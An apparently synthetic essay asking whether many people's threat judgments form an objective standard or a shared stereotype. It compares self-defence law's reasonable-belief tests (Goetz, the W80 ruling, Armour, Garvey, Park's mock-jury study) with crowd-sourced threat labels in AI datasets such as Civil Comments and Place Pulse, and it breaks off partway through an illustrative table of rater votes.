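# Do many people's threat judgments add up to an objective standard, or to a shared stereotype?

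## Threat judgments, reasonable belief and what "objective" can mean

A threat judgment is a person's verdict on whether a person, place or message is dangerous. People mostly make these judgments quickly and privately, but in two settings other people collect and rely on them. In criminal trials, when a defendant pleads self-defence, jurors often have to decide whether the defendant's fear was reasonable, which on one common reading means asking whether an ordinary person would have felt it. In artificial intelligence, developers pay people to mark videos, faces, streets or comments as threatening, then train a model on the majority answer or the average. Both practices use agreement among many people to guard against individual error.

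Suppose a stranger on a dim street stops two steps from a passer-by and reaches quickly into his jacket. An onlooker has about a second to decide whether he is starting an attack. She decides that he is and knocks him down, breaking his wrist. He was reaching for his phone. A shop camera recorded the scene up to the moment his hand went into the jacket. Later, a hundred raters watch the recording and answer the question "Is this man about to attack?" Eighty of them say yes.

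Those eighty votes might show that the onlooker's fear was reasonable, or that the recording deserves the label "threatening". Or they might show only that she and the eighty voters share a way of seeing men who reach into their jackets, or men who look like this one.

### Honest belief and reasonable belief

Lawyers call the onlooker's situation mistaken self-defence, a term that here also covers defending other people. In a comparison of legal systems, Ghanayim (2007) defines it as force that would have been lawful if the facts had been as the defender believed. The mistake must be about the facts, so the doctrine does not apply to a teacher who beats a pupil believing that the law allows it, which is a mistake of law.

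Legal systems disagree about whether a factual mistake can justify a person's act or only excuse it. Justifying her act means she was permitted to do it, while excusing it means she did wrong but does not deserve the blame. Ghanayim argues that a reasonable mistake can only excuse. Anglo-American lawyers have tended to treat the person who makes one as if the attack had been real, on the ground that a society cannot realistically ask people to do better than act on reasonable appearances. The distinction matters to the stranger who wanted his phone, because if she was justified, she did nothing wrong in breaking his wrist.

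In most of the United States, her defence would depend on whether her beliefs were reasonable. Under the standard American rule, as described in Simons's *Self-Defense* (2008), she must honestly and reasonably believe both that the threat is serious enough and that force is necessary to stop it. Simons cites a 1998 count that found only four American jurisdictions with a purely subjective test, under which only the defendant's actual belief matters. Some other states recognise an honest but unreasonable belief as a partial defence for killings. According to Nolo's *Imperfect Self-Defense*, the belief removes the malice that a murder conviction requires, but it does not clear the defendant altogether.

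In English criminal courts, by contrast, jurors judge a defendant on the facts as she honestly believed them to be, even if she was mistaken (*Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, section 76). The reasonableness of her belief still matters, but as evidence of whether she held it. Two justices of the UK Supreme Court, Lloyd-Jones and Stephens (2023), explain in *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General* that the odder the belief, the readier jurors may be to conclude that the defendant never held it. If they decide she did, she may rely on it however unreasonable it was. Jurors then ask whether the force was reasonable for the danger she thought she saw.

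The shooting behind that judgment was similar to the jacket case. In December 2015 a London firearms officer, known in court as W80, opened the door of a car after briefings that the men inside had guns and planned to free two prisoners. W80 said that Jermaine Baker, in the front passenger seat, moved his hands quickly towards a shoulder bag on his chest. W80 shot him dead. The bag contained no gun, but there was an imitation gun in the back of the car.

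Prosecutors, who had to apply the criminal test, brought no charge. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), applied the civil test, under which an officer may rely on a mistaken belief only if the mistake was reasonable. It accepted that W80 honestly believed Baker was reaching for a firearm, but still directed a misconduct hearing. Among its reasons were audio recordings in which some officers told Baker to put his hands up, an order he would have been obeying if he raised them. Neither body disputed the honesty of W80's belief, which was enough to avoid a prosecution but not a hearing.

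The Supreme Court upheld the watchdog's choice of test in 2023. A government-commissioned review, *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* (2025), found a compelling case for changing the test, citing in part its effect on police morale and recruitment. According to the IOPC's *Policy on use of force in transitional cases*, regulations that came into force on 30 June 2026 made the criminal test the standard for misconduct as well.

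Lloyd-Jones and Stephens also set out, from an earlier case, three rules that a court could adopt about the danger itself:

1. An honest belief in the attack is enough.
2. An honest belief is enough, but if it was mistaken, the mistake must have been reasonable.
3. There must in fact have been a real and imminent risk of attack.

If jurors find the onlooker sincere, she satisfies the rule of honest belief. She fails the rule that requires a real attack, because of the phone. Whether she satisfies the rule of reasonable mistake depends on what makes a mistake reasonable, and eighty votes out of a hundred seem to answer that question.

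### What a threat label is

A threat label is the answer that a machine-learning system learns to reproduce. Suppose a company wants software that flags attacks in street-camera footage. Its engineers gather thousands of recordings and attach a label to each. During training, the program predicts a label for a recording, and a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly to bring the prediction closer to the attached label. After many rounds, the engineers test the program on recordings they held back, scoring it against labels of the same kind.

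The engineers pool the hundred verdicts on the jacket recording into one stored answer. A majority vote gives "attack", and averaging gives 0.8. Either way, a program that answers "no attack" loses marks, although there was no attack. Engineers often call the stored answer the "ground truth", which suits a label that comes from an outcome, such as a record of whether the man had a weapon. When the label comes from votes, a high accuracy score means that the program predicts votes well.

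A juror and an engineer also use the eighty votes for different purposes. The juror is judging whether the onlooker can fairly be blamed for what she thought, while the engineer is describing the stranger. The votes could be decent evidence that the onlooker's mistake was forgivable but poor evidence that the stranger was dangerous. Labeling the recording "attack" doesn't preserve that distinction, and the label ends up describing the stranger.

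### Four senses of "objective"

People call both the reasonable-belief test and the pooled label "objective", but the word's meaning varies. Simons complains that criminal lawyers use it both for a requirement of reasonable belief and for the quite different idea that the force was in fact necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) uses "objective" for what is permissible given the facts and "subjective" for what is permissible given the defender's evidence. By that usage, a test of reasonable belief, which American lawyers call objective, counts as subjective.

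At least four meanings need separate names:

- **Independent of the actor.** The verdict does not rest merely on how things looked to the person who acted.
- **Agreed.** Many people reach the same verdict.
- **True.** The verdict matches the facts.
- **Justified.** The verdict meets a defensible norm, such as a rule about what counts as evidence and about treating people fairly.

Independence from the onlooker's view is easy to achieve, because a single juror who disagrees with her provides it, even if that juror is tired, prejudiced or wrong. Most of the appeal of the word "objective" comes from its other three meanings, and people go wrong when they establish agreement and then assume they have also established truth or justification.

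In the jacket case, people agree that "he is about to attack", and they are wrong. That alone does not show that anyone reasoned badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a homeowner has seen on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell to ask for the phone, and she takes aim at him. She can see nothing that distinguishes him from his brother, so her belief that he is dangerous fits her evidence well, though it is false. A hundred people in her place might all have believed the same without breaking any rule about weighing evidence.

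People can also agree without being justified. Suppose a phone in the recording rings faintly just before the stranger's hand moves. Twenty raters hear it and answer no. The other eighty either don't hear it or don't think it matters. The twenty have better grounds for their answer, even though they are outnumbered.

Or suppose the company makes a second recording with another actor, who copies the gesture, the distance and the clothes exactly but belongs to a different social group. Another hundred raters watch it and only forty say "attack". Since nothing else has changed, the group the man seems to belong to is affecting the ratings. The psychologist Birt Duncan ran a similar experiment in 1976, in which he showed people an ambiguous shove. Holroyd and Picinali report in *Implicit Bias, Self-Defence, and the Reasonable Person* that observers took the shove for violent hostility when a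 black person shoved a white person, and for playing around when a white person shoved a black one. They caution that racial attitudes in 1976 may have differed from those of today, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration that group membership can affect threat judgments than as a measure of how much it does so now.

A judgment can also be right without good grounds. If the stranger in the first recording had a knife instead of a phone, and everything the raters saw stayed the same, the eighty would be right. But if they were responding to his apparent group, their grounds would be no better than before, because they would have given the same answer about the phone. Holroyd and Picinali make this point about belief in general: a belief that rests on bias can violate a norm of evidence even when it is true.

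### Error, bias and stereotype

When a hundred people misjudge the same recording, averaging their judgments removes only part of the error. Idiosyncratic error differs from person to person and averages to zero. One rater who was robbed last month may overestimate the threat, another who grew up on a similar street may underestimate it, and a third may press the wrong key. With enough raters, these errors largely cancel. Shared bias points the same way in most members of the population, so adding more people from that population does not average it away. Simple formulas for the error of a crowd express this exactly.

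Shared bias need not involve prejudice. Holroyd and Picinali mention the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. If you asked a hundred people which line is longer, most would pick the same one. Their agreement reflects how human eyesight works, and you would need a ruler to find out that the lines are equal.

A stereotype is an association between a social group and a trait, such as dangerousness, that people apply to an individual because the individual seems to belong to the group. It is one possible source of shared bias. People can absorb such an association from their surroundings while sincerely rejecting it, so asking raters whether they are prejudiced does little to settle whether they hold it. The association is also stronger in some people than in others. Holroyd and Picinali report a 2003 study by Hugenberg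 and Bodenhausen in which white participants more readily saw anger in black faces than in white ones, and those with stronger implicit bias were readier to judge an ambiguous black face hostile. A stereotype can therefore produce both shared error, from its average strength, and idiosyncratic error, from individual differences around that average. Pooling judgments removes the idiosyncratic error but leaves the shared error in place.

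A bias is a departure from a standard, so calling the eighty biased means nothing unless we say which standard they depart from. If the standard is the majority verdict itself, the majority is unbiased by definition, and the twenty who heard the phone ring are wrong. A developer who scores individual raters by how often they match the majority has adopted this standard, perhaps without noticing.

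A different standard is to compare threat judgments with outcomes. Researchers could collect a thousand recordings of people reaching into their jackets, find out what each person pulled out, and check whether raters predict attacks too often, either overall or for one group. This comes closest to an objective measure, but it leaves open how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Someone who would rather be wrong about ten phones than miss one knife will overpredict attacks on purpose, and we can't tell from the recordings whether it is fair to impose that tradeoff on the people with phones.

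Holroyd and Picinali measure bias against the norm that "perceptual judgements influenced by distortive biases do not provide justification for belief". They think this norm is fairly uncontroversial, but admit that it is hard to know when one's own perception is distorted. A critic can object that an association between a group and violence might carry real statistical information, so a judgment that violates the norm could still match outcomes well. Holroyd and Picinali reply that implicit associations are too crude, and too unresponsive to evidence, to encode such statistics. Whether or not the reply succeeds, the dispute is about which standard to use as well as how people judge, and counting votes cannot settle which standard is right.

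None of this justifies relying on the actor's own view instead. Writing on race and self-defence, Lee (1996) grants that objective standards are not always neutral but still prefers them, because a subjective standard lets the defendant's own racial bias control the result. Courts have had to define an objective standard, as New York's highest court did in People v. Goetz, a case about a subway shooting. Developers also define one whenever they choose a rule for turning votes into labels. In both settings, the question is when many people's agreement about a threat is a reason to think their judgment true or justified, and when it shows only how widely they share a stereotype.

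## How self-defence law makes the typical person's fear a standard

If the onlooker who broke the stranger's wrist stood trial in New York, the judge would instruct the jurors, and they would have to decide for themselves what an ordinary person would have feared. They would probably never hear that eighty out of a hundred people saw an attack in the recording.

Under the instruction, jurors apply the American rule by deciding first whether the defendant's belief was honest and then whether it was reasonable. Prosecutors must disprove one or the other beyond a reasonable doubt, so a juror who only suspects that she overreacted should acquit.

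Lawyers have tended to explain "reasonable" with stock characters. Armour (1997), in *Negrophobia and Reasonable Racism*, lists several, including the average man, the man in the street and a householder who mows the lawn in his shirtsleeves. Armour argues that because jurors are fairly typical people themselves, in practice they imagine themselves in the defendant's place and ask whether they would have believed the same thing. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, in *How to make a reasonable person*, likewise cite studies in which people's own behaviour often shaped their view of what is reasonable.

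The jury therefore estimates the typical person's fear from a very small sample, its own members. Each juror considers how dangerous the situation seems to them, assumes that reaction is fairly normal, and argues with the others. Nobody measures how many people outside the courtroom would have been afraid. The jury gives its verdict without reasons, so an outsider cannot tell from an acquittal whether the jurors thought the fear was common, thought it was justified, or had doubts about something else.

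### The subway shooting

The best-known American case on reasonable fear began on 22 December 1984, when Bernhard Goetz, a 37-year-old white man, boarded a New York subway train with an unlicensed pistol in his waistband. Four black teenagers, Troy Canty, Darryl Cabey, James Ramseur and Barry Allen, were in the same car. In *People v Goetz* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals summarised what happened next, based on the evidence before the grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges.

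Canty walked up to Goetz, possibly with Allen beside him, and said "give me five dollars". None of the four showed a weapon, though two had screwdrivers inside their coats, which they said were for breaking into the coin boxes of video machines. Goetz stood up and fired four shots. He hit Canty in the chest, Allen in the back and Ramseur through the arm and into his side. The shot at Cabey missed. Goetz looked around, then fired again at Cabey, who was now sitting on a bench. The bullet severed Cabey's spinal cord and paralysed him.

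Nine days later Goetz surrendered to police in New Hampshire and made two taped statements. He had bought a gun after muggers injured him in 1981, and had twice scared off attackers by showing it. He was certain none of the four had a gun. But he said he knew from Canty's smile that they wanted to "play with me", and he feared being "maimed". He also said he had meant to murder them, and had told Cabey before the last shot, "You seem to be all right, here's another".

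A first grand jury charged Goetz only with possessing guns. A second, which heard from Canty and Ramseur, charged him with attempted murder and assault. When one of its jurors asked what "reasonably believes" meant, the prosecutor told the jurors to decide whether Goetz had acted as a reasonable man in his situation would. Two lower courts threw out most of the charges because of that answer. They read the statute's phrase "he reasonably believes" to cover any belief that seemed reasonable to Goetz himself.

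The Court of Appeals reversed them in July 1986. The judges noted that New York's legislators had borrowed much of their wording from the Model Penal Code, a template drafted by the American Law Institute, under which a defendant need only believe that force is necessary. But the legislators had added the word "reasonably". If it meant "reasonable to him", it would add almost nothing to the requirement of honest belief. The judges also feared that people would set their own standards for using force, and that someone with delusions could kill with impunity.

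These are good reasons not to let a defendant judge his own fear, but they don't justify letting the average person judge it. The New York Court of Appeals relied on older formulas to define the reasonable man, including a 1937 commission's "man of ordinary courage" and an earlier ruling's "ordinarily prudent and cautious man". Both phrases mix what is ordinary with what is good, and the judges did not say how a jury should weigh the two.

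Goetz's lawyers objected that an objective test would stop jurors from considering that muggers had once injured him. The judges disagreed, saying jurors could consider how the people involved moved, anything the defendant knew about them, everyone's physical attributes, and past experiences that could give him a reasonable basis for his fear. In *People v. Wesley*, the same court later described the test as both subjective and objective, and asked what a reasonable person with the defendant's background and experiences would conclude.

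To apply this list, jurors must already have some idea of which inferences are reasonable, such as whether a past mugging supports a fear of four new strangers. The *Goetz* opinion also never mentions anyone's race, and nothing in it forbids a juror from counting skin colour among the "physical attributes".

Nobody at the trial openly discussed race either, although Goetz's lawyer, Barry Slotnick, called the teenagers "savages", "vultures" and "predators". In June 1987 the jury acquitted Goetz of everything except one count of illegally possessing a gun. He received a year in prison, probation and a fine for that count. Cabey sued him and won a $43 million judgment in 1996.

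Armour describes the acquittal as a success for Slotnick's appeal to racial fear, but the jurors' reasoning seems to have been odder. Garvey (2008), in *Self-Defense and the Mistaken Racist*, draws on a book about the trial and a juror's memoir to report that the jurors never reached self-defence on attempted murder. They decided that because Goetz had intended to protect himself, he had not intended to kill, so prosecutors had failed to prove the crime. His fear plainly mattered, since they used it to infer his intent, but they acquitted him of attempted murder without finding that a reasonable person would have shared it.

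### The case for the typical person

The view that jurors should excuse a common fear is more defensible than *Goetz* might suggest. Armour, who ends up rejecting it, gives the example of a roll of keys that looks just like a gun in the flickering light of a bank lobby. If nearly anyone would have seen a gun, we have little reason to blame the person who did, since her mistake doesn't show that she was unusually careless or hostile. She was unlucky to be in the lobby, and a jury that convicts her is punishing her for a mistake its own members would have made.

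Fair notice also favours using the typical person's fear as the standard, because a standard that most people cannot meet gives them little guidance about how to stay within the law. The onlooker had no time to consult a theory of justified belief, but she had an ordinary sense of danger and could expect her neighbours to have much the same one. The average can be a demanding standard as well as a lenient one. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that life in society required "a certain average of conduct", and he would have held people to it even when their failure was a misfortune.

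If "reasonable" does not mean what ordinary people would think, someone has to define it, probably a judge. Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court embraced this conclusion in a 2014 judgment. He wrote that courts establish how the reasonable man behaves by applying a legal standard, and that testimony from actual reasonable men would be irrelevant. A defendant facing prison might prefer the judgment of twelve jurors who have walked home at night to such a standard.

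The argument from blame is the strongest of these, and it works best when the mistake comes from poor light or lack of time. It assumes that if most people make a mistake, they could not have been expected to avoid it, which is sometimes false. If most drivers glance at their phones, a driver who causes an accident by doing so has made a typical mistake but is still at fault.

### The "reasonable racist"

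Armour asks what happens when the common mistake is racial. In his central example, a woman is withdrawing cash from a machine in a bank lobby on a rainy night. A young black man in a trench coat walks in and reaches inside his coat. She draws a pistol. He thrusts out his hand, which is holding his wallet, and shouts at her not to shoot. She kills him, and he dies clutching his bank card. At her trial she could offer what Armour calls the defence of the reasonable racist:

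1. Most people in her society would have been quicker to fear the man because he was black.
2. A belief that most people would have formed is a reasonable belief.
3. Therefore her fear was reasonable.

Armour largely grants the opening premise. He cites a 1990 University of Chicago study in which more than half of Americans agreed that black people tend to be "violence prone", and news reports of shopkeepers and taxi drivers who turned black customers away. He assumes for the sake of argument that most Americans are consciously hostile to black people, though he does not accept that claim. The survey is now more than thirty years old, and agreeing with a statement about a group does not show that someone would fear a particular man in a lobby. Still, a defendant would need little more than this to persuade jurors who already feel the same fear.

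The second premise is the problem. Armour thinks people find it appealing because they don't distinguish between whether a belief is typical, whether it is accurate, and whether the person who holds it deserves blame.

People usually treat a widespread belief as accurate until they have reason to doubt it, and daily life would be very difficult if they didn't. Armour illustrates how such a belief can be wrong by moving the shooting to the early seventeenth century. A shopkeeper kills an old woman in a pointed hat because he thinks she is casting a spell, when she is only reaching for her money. His neighbours also believe in witches, so a jury of them would find his fear reasonable.

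Accurate beliefs can also be rare. A woman whose partner beats her may know that calling the police or leaving would put her in greater danger. Jurors who have never lived with a violent partner may think she could simply have left. Armour complains that some courts would call the jurors' belief "objective" and admit evidence of hers only under a "subjective" test, even though hers is correct.

Before a modern jury, the shopkeeper could admit that there are no witches but still argue that he is not to blame, because any man of his time would have made the same mistake. Armour replies that people have never consistently accepted this excuse. The same reasoning would excuse an individual German for his anti-Semitism in the 1930s, or an American slave owner whose neighbours also owned slaves.

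Armour needs a test of reasonableness other than popularity, and he wants one that does not depend on a God's-eye view of morality. He distinguishes popular morality, whatever most people approve of at the time, from social morality, the standards rooted in a community's aspirations for itself. Constitutional promises belong to social morality even while the public is breaking them. The United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War with wide support, and later apologised and paid compensation by appeal to principles it had held all along. Armour counts avoiding racial discrimination among those principles, so he concludes that courts must keep irrational racial bias out of the reasonable person standard, however common the bias is.

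Armour cites the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case as legal precedent. A tugboat owner had not fitted a reliable radio and argued that most other owners had not either. Judge Learned Hand ruled that an entire trade may have lagged behind in adopting safety devices, and that courts must ultimately decide which precautions people have to take. Armour holds that this applies equally in criminal cases.

In the two jacket recordings, the same movements drew eighty votes against one man and forty against a man from another group. If "reasonable" means "what most people would believe", the onlooker may lawfully knock down the first man but may not touch the second. The first man has less legal protection from violence because more people fear him, and he cannot change that by behaving well.

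I would put less weight on the tugboat, since the step from *T.J. Hooper* to the criminal courts is the weakest in the argument.

The woman in the lobby had a second or two to decide, while a tug owner has months to buy a radio. If she loses in court she may go to prison for murder, whereas he has to pay for lost cargo. Armour shows that a fear isn't reasonable just because it is common, but he still has to show that a person who acts on such a fear deserves to be punished for murder.

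### Punishing a belief

Garvey argues that she does not. To simplify the facts of the real case, he invents a defendant, Goetz*, who fires once and kills one young black man. Goetz* sincerely believes that he is about to die and that only deadly force will save him, but he would not have believed this if the young man had been white.

On the usual analysis, jurors must decide whether the reasonable person is a racist, and convict if they decide he is not. Garvey objects that they would then be convicting Goetz* for what he believes. He argues that a liberal state may punish people for choosing to cause or risk harm when the law does not permit it, but not for having racist beliefs or desires. Garvey would acquit Goetz* because the law would have permitted him to shoot if the facts had been as he believed.

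Garvey's principle would protect Goetz* just as well if he were the only racist in New York, because only the sincerity of his belief matters, roughly as in English criminal law. Armour and Garvey disagree about the verdict, but neither thinks it should depend on how many other people share the fear.

One reply to Garvey is that Goetz* is on trial for the killing, not for his belief. He may think what he likes about black people on the subway as long as he shoots nobody. Garvey can answer that two people might fire in the same circumstances, each equally sure of dying otherwise, and the jury would convict only the one whose certainty came from racism, so only the belief would explain the different verdicts.

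A more promising reply is that people have some responsibility for how they form the beliefs that lead them to use a gun. Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant who forms a mistaken belief recklessly or negligently can still be guilty of a homicide offence that requires only recklessness or negligence. Jurors could then punish Goetz* for carelessness about another person's life, but less severely than a murderer. New York's legislators rejected this option and made self-defence either a complete defence or no defence, which is partly why the choice between Armour and Garvey looks so stark there.

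Garvey also quotes the legal scholar Peter Westen, who would have jurors ask what someone with all of the defendant's traits would have believed if that person fully respected the interests the statute protects. For Goetz*, jurors would imagine a man with his build, eyesight and history but without his disregard for black lives. The test is plainly normative, and jurors could apply it without knowing what most people fear.

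### An average or a norm

Legal scholars have argued, well beyond self-defence, about whether reasonable conduct is what people commonly do (the statistical view) or what they ought to do (the normative view). They have variously explained the normative view as requiring people to maximise welfare, respect equal freedom, show care for others or live up to the community's values.

Most recent writers prefer the normative view. Miller and Perry (2012) state it most strongly in *The Reasonable Person*, a study of American accident law. They argue that only normative definitions are logically acceptable, because definitions based on observed practice or opinion fail on logical grounds, while normative ones face practical problems that courts can partly overcome. They do not say which norm is right. The philosopher of law John Gardner proposes that the reasonable person is simply the justified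 person, whose actions, beliefs and fears are all justified. This definition fits self-defence well, but it gives a juror little help in deciding which fears are justified.

The statistical view also has a technical problem. A court that wanted to build the reasonable man out of real people's opinions would need a rule for combining them. According to Miller, in *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein proved that any method that satisfies several attractive conditions at once must follow one person's opinion. Miller sets the problem up differently and arrives at a "union rule", the most inclusive rule that still respects a basic form of unanimity. Under this rule, conduct is reasonable if anyone in the group thinks it is, so a jury must be unanimous to condemn it.

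Under majority rule, the onlooker's fear in the jacket recordings is reasonable against the man with eighty votes and unreasonable against the man with forty. Under the union rule, it is reasonable against both. The union rule treats the two men alike, but only because it would excuse almost any fear that a single rater shared. The *Goetz* judges came closer to this lenient rule than one might expect when they told jurors to ask whether a reasonable person "could" have held the defendant's beliefs. The test in *Wesley* is what such a person "would" conclude, which is harder to satisfy.

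### How lay people judge what is reasonable

Lay jurors apply the word "reasonable", and Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, ran three online experiments to find out what they take it to mean. Some participants estimated the average amount of each quantity, others the ideal amount, and others the reasonable amount. The first two experiments used twenty everyday quantities, such as calories eaten per day, and the second placed the question in a legal setting. The third used thirteen quantities drawn from legal disputes.

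The amount participants considered reasonable tended to fall between the average and the ideal. For the delay before a criminal trial, they put the average at seventeen weeks, the ideal at seven and the reasonable delay at ten. For the time allowed to return a product, they put the average at four weeks, the ideal at six and the reasonable time at five. Average and ideal together predicted the reasonable amount better than either did alone. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of the common and the good, and argues that courts should apply it that way.

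These results are group means, so they do not show that each participant had a hybrid idea of "reasonable". If three people in ten took the word to mean the average delay of seventeen weeks, and the other seven took it to mean the ideal of seven, the mean would also be ten weeks. A jury split this way would disagree about what its instruction meant. The finding is also hard to apply to fear, because a person half as prejudiced as the average is an odd model of reasonable belief, even if ten weeks is a sensible compromise between seven and seventeen.

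Tobia et al. (2025) have since looked for a common core of reasonableness across cultures. Wu and colleagues count that study as support for the hybrid view, though they note that other researchers dispute it. They also cite Jaeger (2021) as evidence that lay people think of reasonableness more as what people tend to do than as what maximises welfare.

Wu and colleagues investigated how people construct a reasonable person. They wrote eleven short legal cases and gave each defendant fifteen features, including age, temperament and the steps that led to the harm. In one case, Nadia's husband, who has been to jail for abusing her, comes home drunk, threatens to kill her some day and starts hitting her, and she shoots him. A group of 150 participants rated the features on qualities such as how normal they were. Another 200 made judgments about the cases, and some of them said which features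 a reasonable person in the same situation would share.

Participants mostly imagined the reasonable person by starting from the defendant and making few changes. They kept 59% of the features and marked only 6% as different, and nearly all of the differences were actions. Normality best predicted which features they kept, with each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplying the odds by about 3.7. They rated Nadia's fright as more normal and less controllable than her other actions. If jurors treat a racial fear in the same way, they will attribute it to the reasonable person when it seems normal to them, without anyone arguing for it. That is a guess, because Nadia feared a man who was hitting her, which is very different from fearing a man because of his race.

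What seems normal also depends on who is judging. The legal scholars Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman showed people the police video of a car chase from *Scott v. Harris*, a US Supreme Court case about an officer's use of force. Most viewers thought the driver posed a lethal threat, but members of some social groups did not. A single figure for what "most people" saw would hide that difference, and a defendant's chances could depend on which groups the jurors came from.

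Official records suggest that race matters to decisions about justified killing. Park, in *Racialized Self-Defense*, cites a congressional review of shootings between strangers from 2001 to 2010. Police classed 35% of white civilians' killings of black people as justified, compared with 3% of black civilians' killings of white people. But police made those decisions, not jurors, and the circumstances of the killings may have differed.

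In an experiment published in 2022, Park held the circumstances fixed. The 270 participants, recruited online, read the facts of the Goetz shooting as mock jurors. Half saw photographs of four black victims, and the rest saw photographs of four white victims. Each participant also read one of three versions of the defence lawyer's statement, which either mentioned race openly, hinted at it by calling the victims wolves, or did neither. They then rated from 0 to 100 how far the defendant could reasonably have believed he faced a physical threat. Park told them that a reasonable belief is one an ordinary and prudent person would hold in the same circumstances.

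After Park removed people who had failed comprehension or attention checks, 242 remained. Their average ratings were:

| Lawyer's statement | Black victims | White victims |
|---|---|---|
| No reference to race | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| Open reference to race | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Hints at race | 79.2 | 79.0 |

Park expected hints to bring out racial attitudes more strongly than open references, because people who notice that race is an issue try to suppress their prejudice. But Park found no statistically significant difference between the two. One of three measures of racial attitude was more strongly linked to the ratings when the lawyer left race out than when he mentioned it openly, but the other two were not.

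Park does not report a direct test of whether the victims' race changed the ratings. The averages do not suggest that participants found the fear more reasonable when the victims were black. But the differences are small, and with about forty people in each group and widely spread answers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Park also kept the victims' real names, so anyone who recognised the case would have known the victims were black whatever the photographs showed.

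The ratings did vary with the participants' attitudes. Among those who saw black victims, people who scored higher on a scale of racial resentment found the fear more reasonable, as did people who favoured a more hierarchical society. Both correlations were 0.33, which is moderate and leaves most of the variation unexplained. But they fit the worry that jurors who rely on their own sense of danger will also be influenced by their racial attitudes, even when the average rating barely changes.

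Park concludes that courts should focus on choosing jurors who are sincerely motivated to avoid prejudice, but the experiment gives that proposal little direct support. Participants who reported stronger motivation rated the fear only slightly less reasonable, and the correlation (−0.13 among those who saw black victims) was not statistically significant.

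## How raters' votes become threat labels for AI

Engineers turn raters' private reactions into a threat label by arithmetic, usually without the raters ever meeting, whereas jurors reach a verdict by arguing with one another. The engineers first have to decide whom to ask, what to ask, how many answers to collect and what to discard, and each choice affects whose fears the label reflects.

### One comment and its threat score

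Suppose a woman commenting on a news article asks a friend whether he needs her address for Saturday's barbecue. He replies, "I know where you live." A moderator wants software that can tell whether replies like this are threats.

The exchange could have ended up in Civil Comments, an archive of nearly two million comments that readers posted on about fifty English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. When the commenting service closed, it left the archive open to researchers. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, then had crowd workers label the comments. According to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, which distributes a copy, the raters could not see the comment being replied to, so they would have read "I know where you live" without the mention of a barbecue.

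In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) report that raters labeled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", then answered questions about particular kinds of toxicity. Threat is one of the kinds in the published data. The project defines a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation, so raters, much like jurors, have to guess how another person would react.

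A rater could also read the question as asking how the comment strikes him personally. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) argues that dataset creators should decide whether to encourage or discourage raters' subjectivity. If they don't, each rater decides for himself how to read the question, and the pooled score mixes answers to different questions.

VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that most comments went to between three and ten raters, though a few went to thousands. The threat score is the fraction of raters who marked the comment as a threat. If six out of ten mark the barbecue reply, it scores 0.6. VentureBeat says that when seven in ten raters call a comment toxic, a system might predict a 70% chance that someone will find it toxic. On that reading, 0.6 is a fair estimate of the chance that a stranger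 who saw the reply out of context would take it as a threat.

But many users of the data want a yes or a no. In an earlier Jigsaw collection, built from Wikipedia discussion pages, TensorFlow lists threat as 0 or 1 depending on what most raters said. Civil Comments keeps the fraction, but anyone can round it. Analysis code from the Community Data Science Collective, for example, labels a comment a threat if its score is at least 0.5. Under that rule, two raters out of four are enough, and the barbecue reply is labeled a threat with no record of the four people who disagreed.

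Jigsaw published the individual answers, so a careful user could recover how the raters split on a comment, though not what they were thinking. The archive also leaves out the commenters' user IDs, which protects them but makes it hard to find out whether anyone who wrote a threatening comment later acted on it. Researchers later had people rate the toxicity of about ten thousand comments with the previous comment visible, but the published data has no matching score for threat.

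The lack of an outcome matters most when the labels differ between groups. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of all comments count as toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexuality. Abusive commenters may single out gay people, raters may treat the subject itself as a sign of abuse, or the project may have picked an unusual set of comments to label. Borkan and colleagues list all three kinds of cause for bias in toxicity models, and say that their tests assume reliable labels. More votes from the same raters would not separate these causes.

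### Which street looks safer?

Place Pulse 2.0 collected judgments about places by having people compare pictures rather than score them. For *Deep Learning the City*, Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) laid a grid over 56 cities in 28 countries and downloaded 110,988 Google Street View pictures taken between 2007 and 2012. Their website showed each visitor two random pictures and asked one of six questions, such as "Which place looks safer?", which the visitor answered by clicking on one of the pictures.

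Between May 2013 and February 2016, 81,630 volunteers made about 1.17 million of these comparisons, including 370,134 about safety. Many volunteers came through media coverage, and others through Facebook advertisements aimed at English speakers interested in online games, architecture, cities, sociology or urban planning. More than half were in the United States or India. Participation was very uneven, with 6,118 people making one comparison each and one person making 7,168.

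Dubey and colleagues did not ask volunteers for their age, sex or background. They relied on the first Place Pulse study, which covered 4,109 pictures from two American and two Austrian cities and found that age, gender and location did not drive people's preferences. They took this to mean that the data had no significant cultural bias.

If young and old, men and women, and people in different countries choose the same streets, that shows only that the groups don't differ much in their bias. They could all share the same one. For example, if every group mistakes peeling paint for a sign of crime, and paint peels mainly where people are poor, the groups will agree closely and all overestimate the danger of poor streets. To detect a shared bias, a researcher would have to compare the clicks with something like crime records.

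### Counting and averaging

The effect of each pooling rule is easiest to see when we know the truth. Suppose five raters watch six recordings of men reaching into their jackets. In the table, 1 means "attack" and 0 means "no attack". The last column shows what each man took out, which the engineers don't know.

| Recording | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli | Mean | Majority | What he took out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
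| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | attack | knife |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | no attack | tissue |
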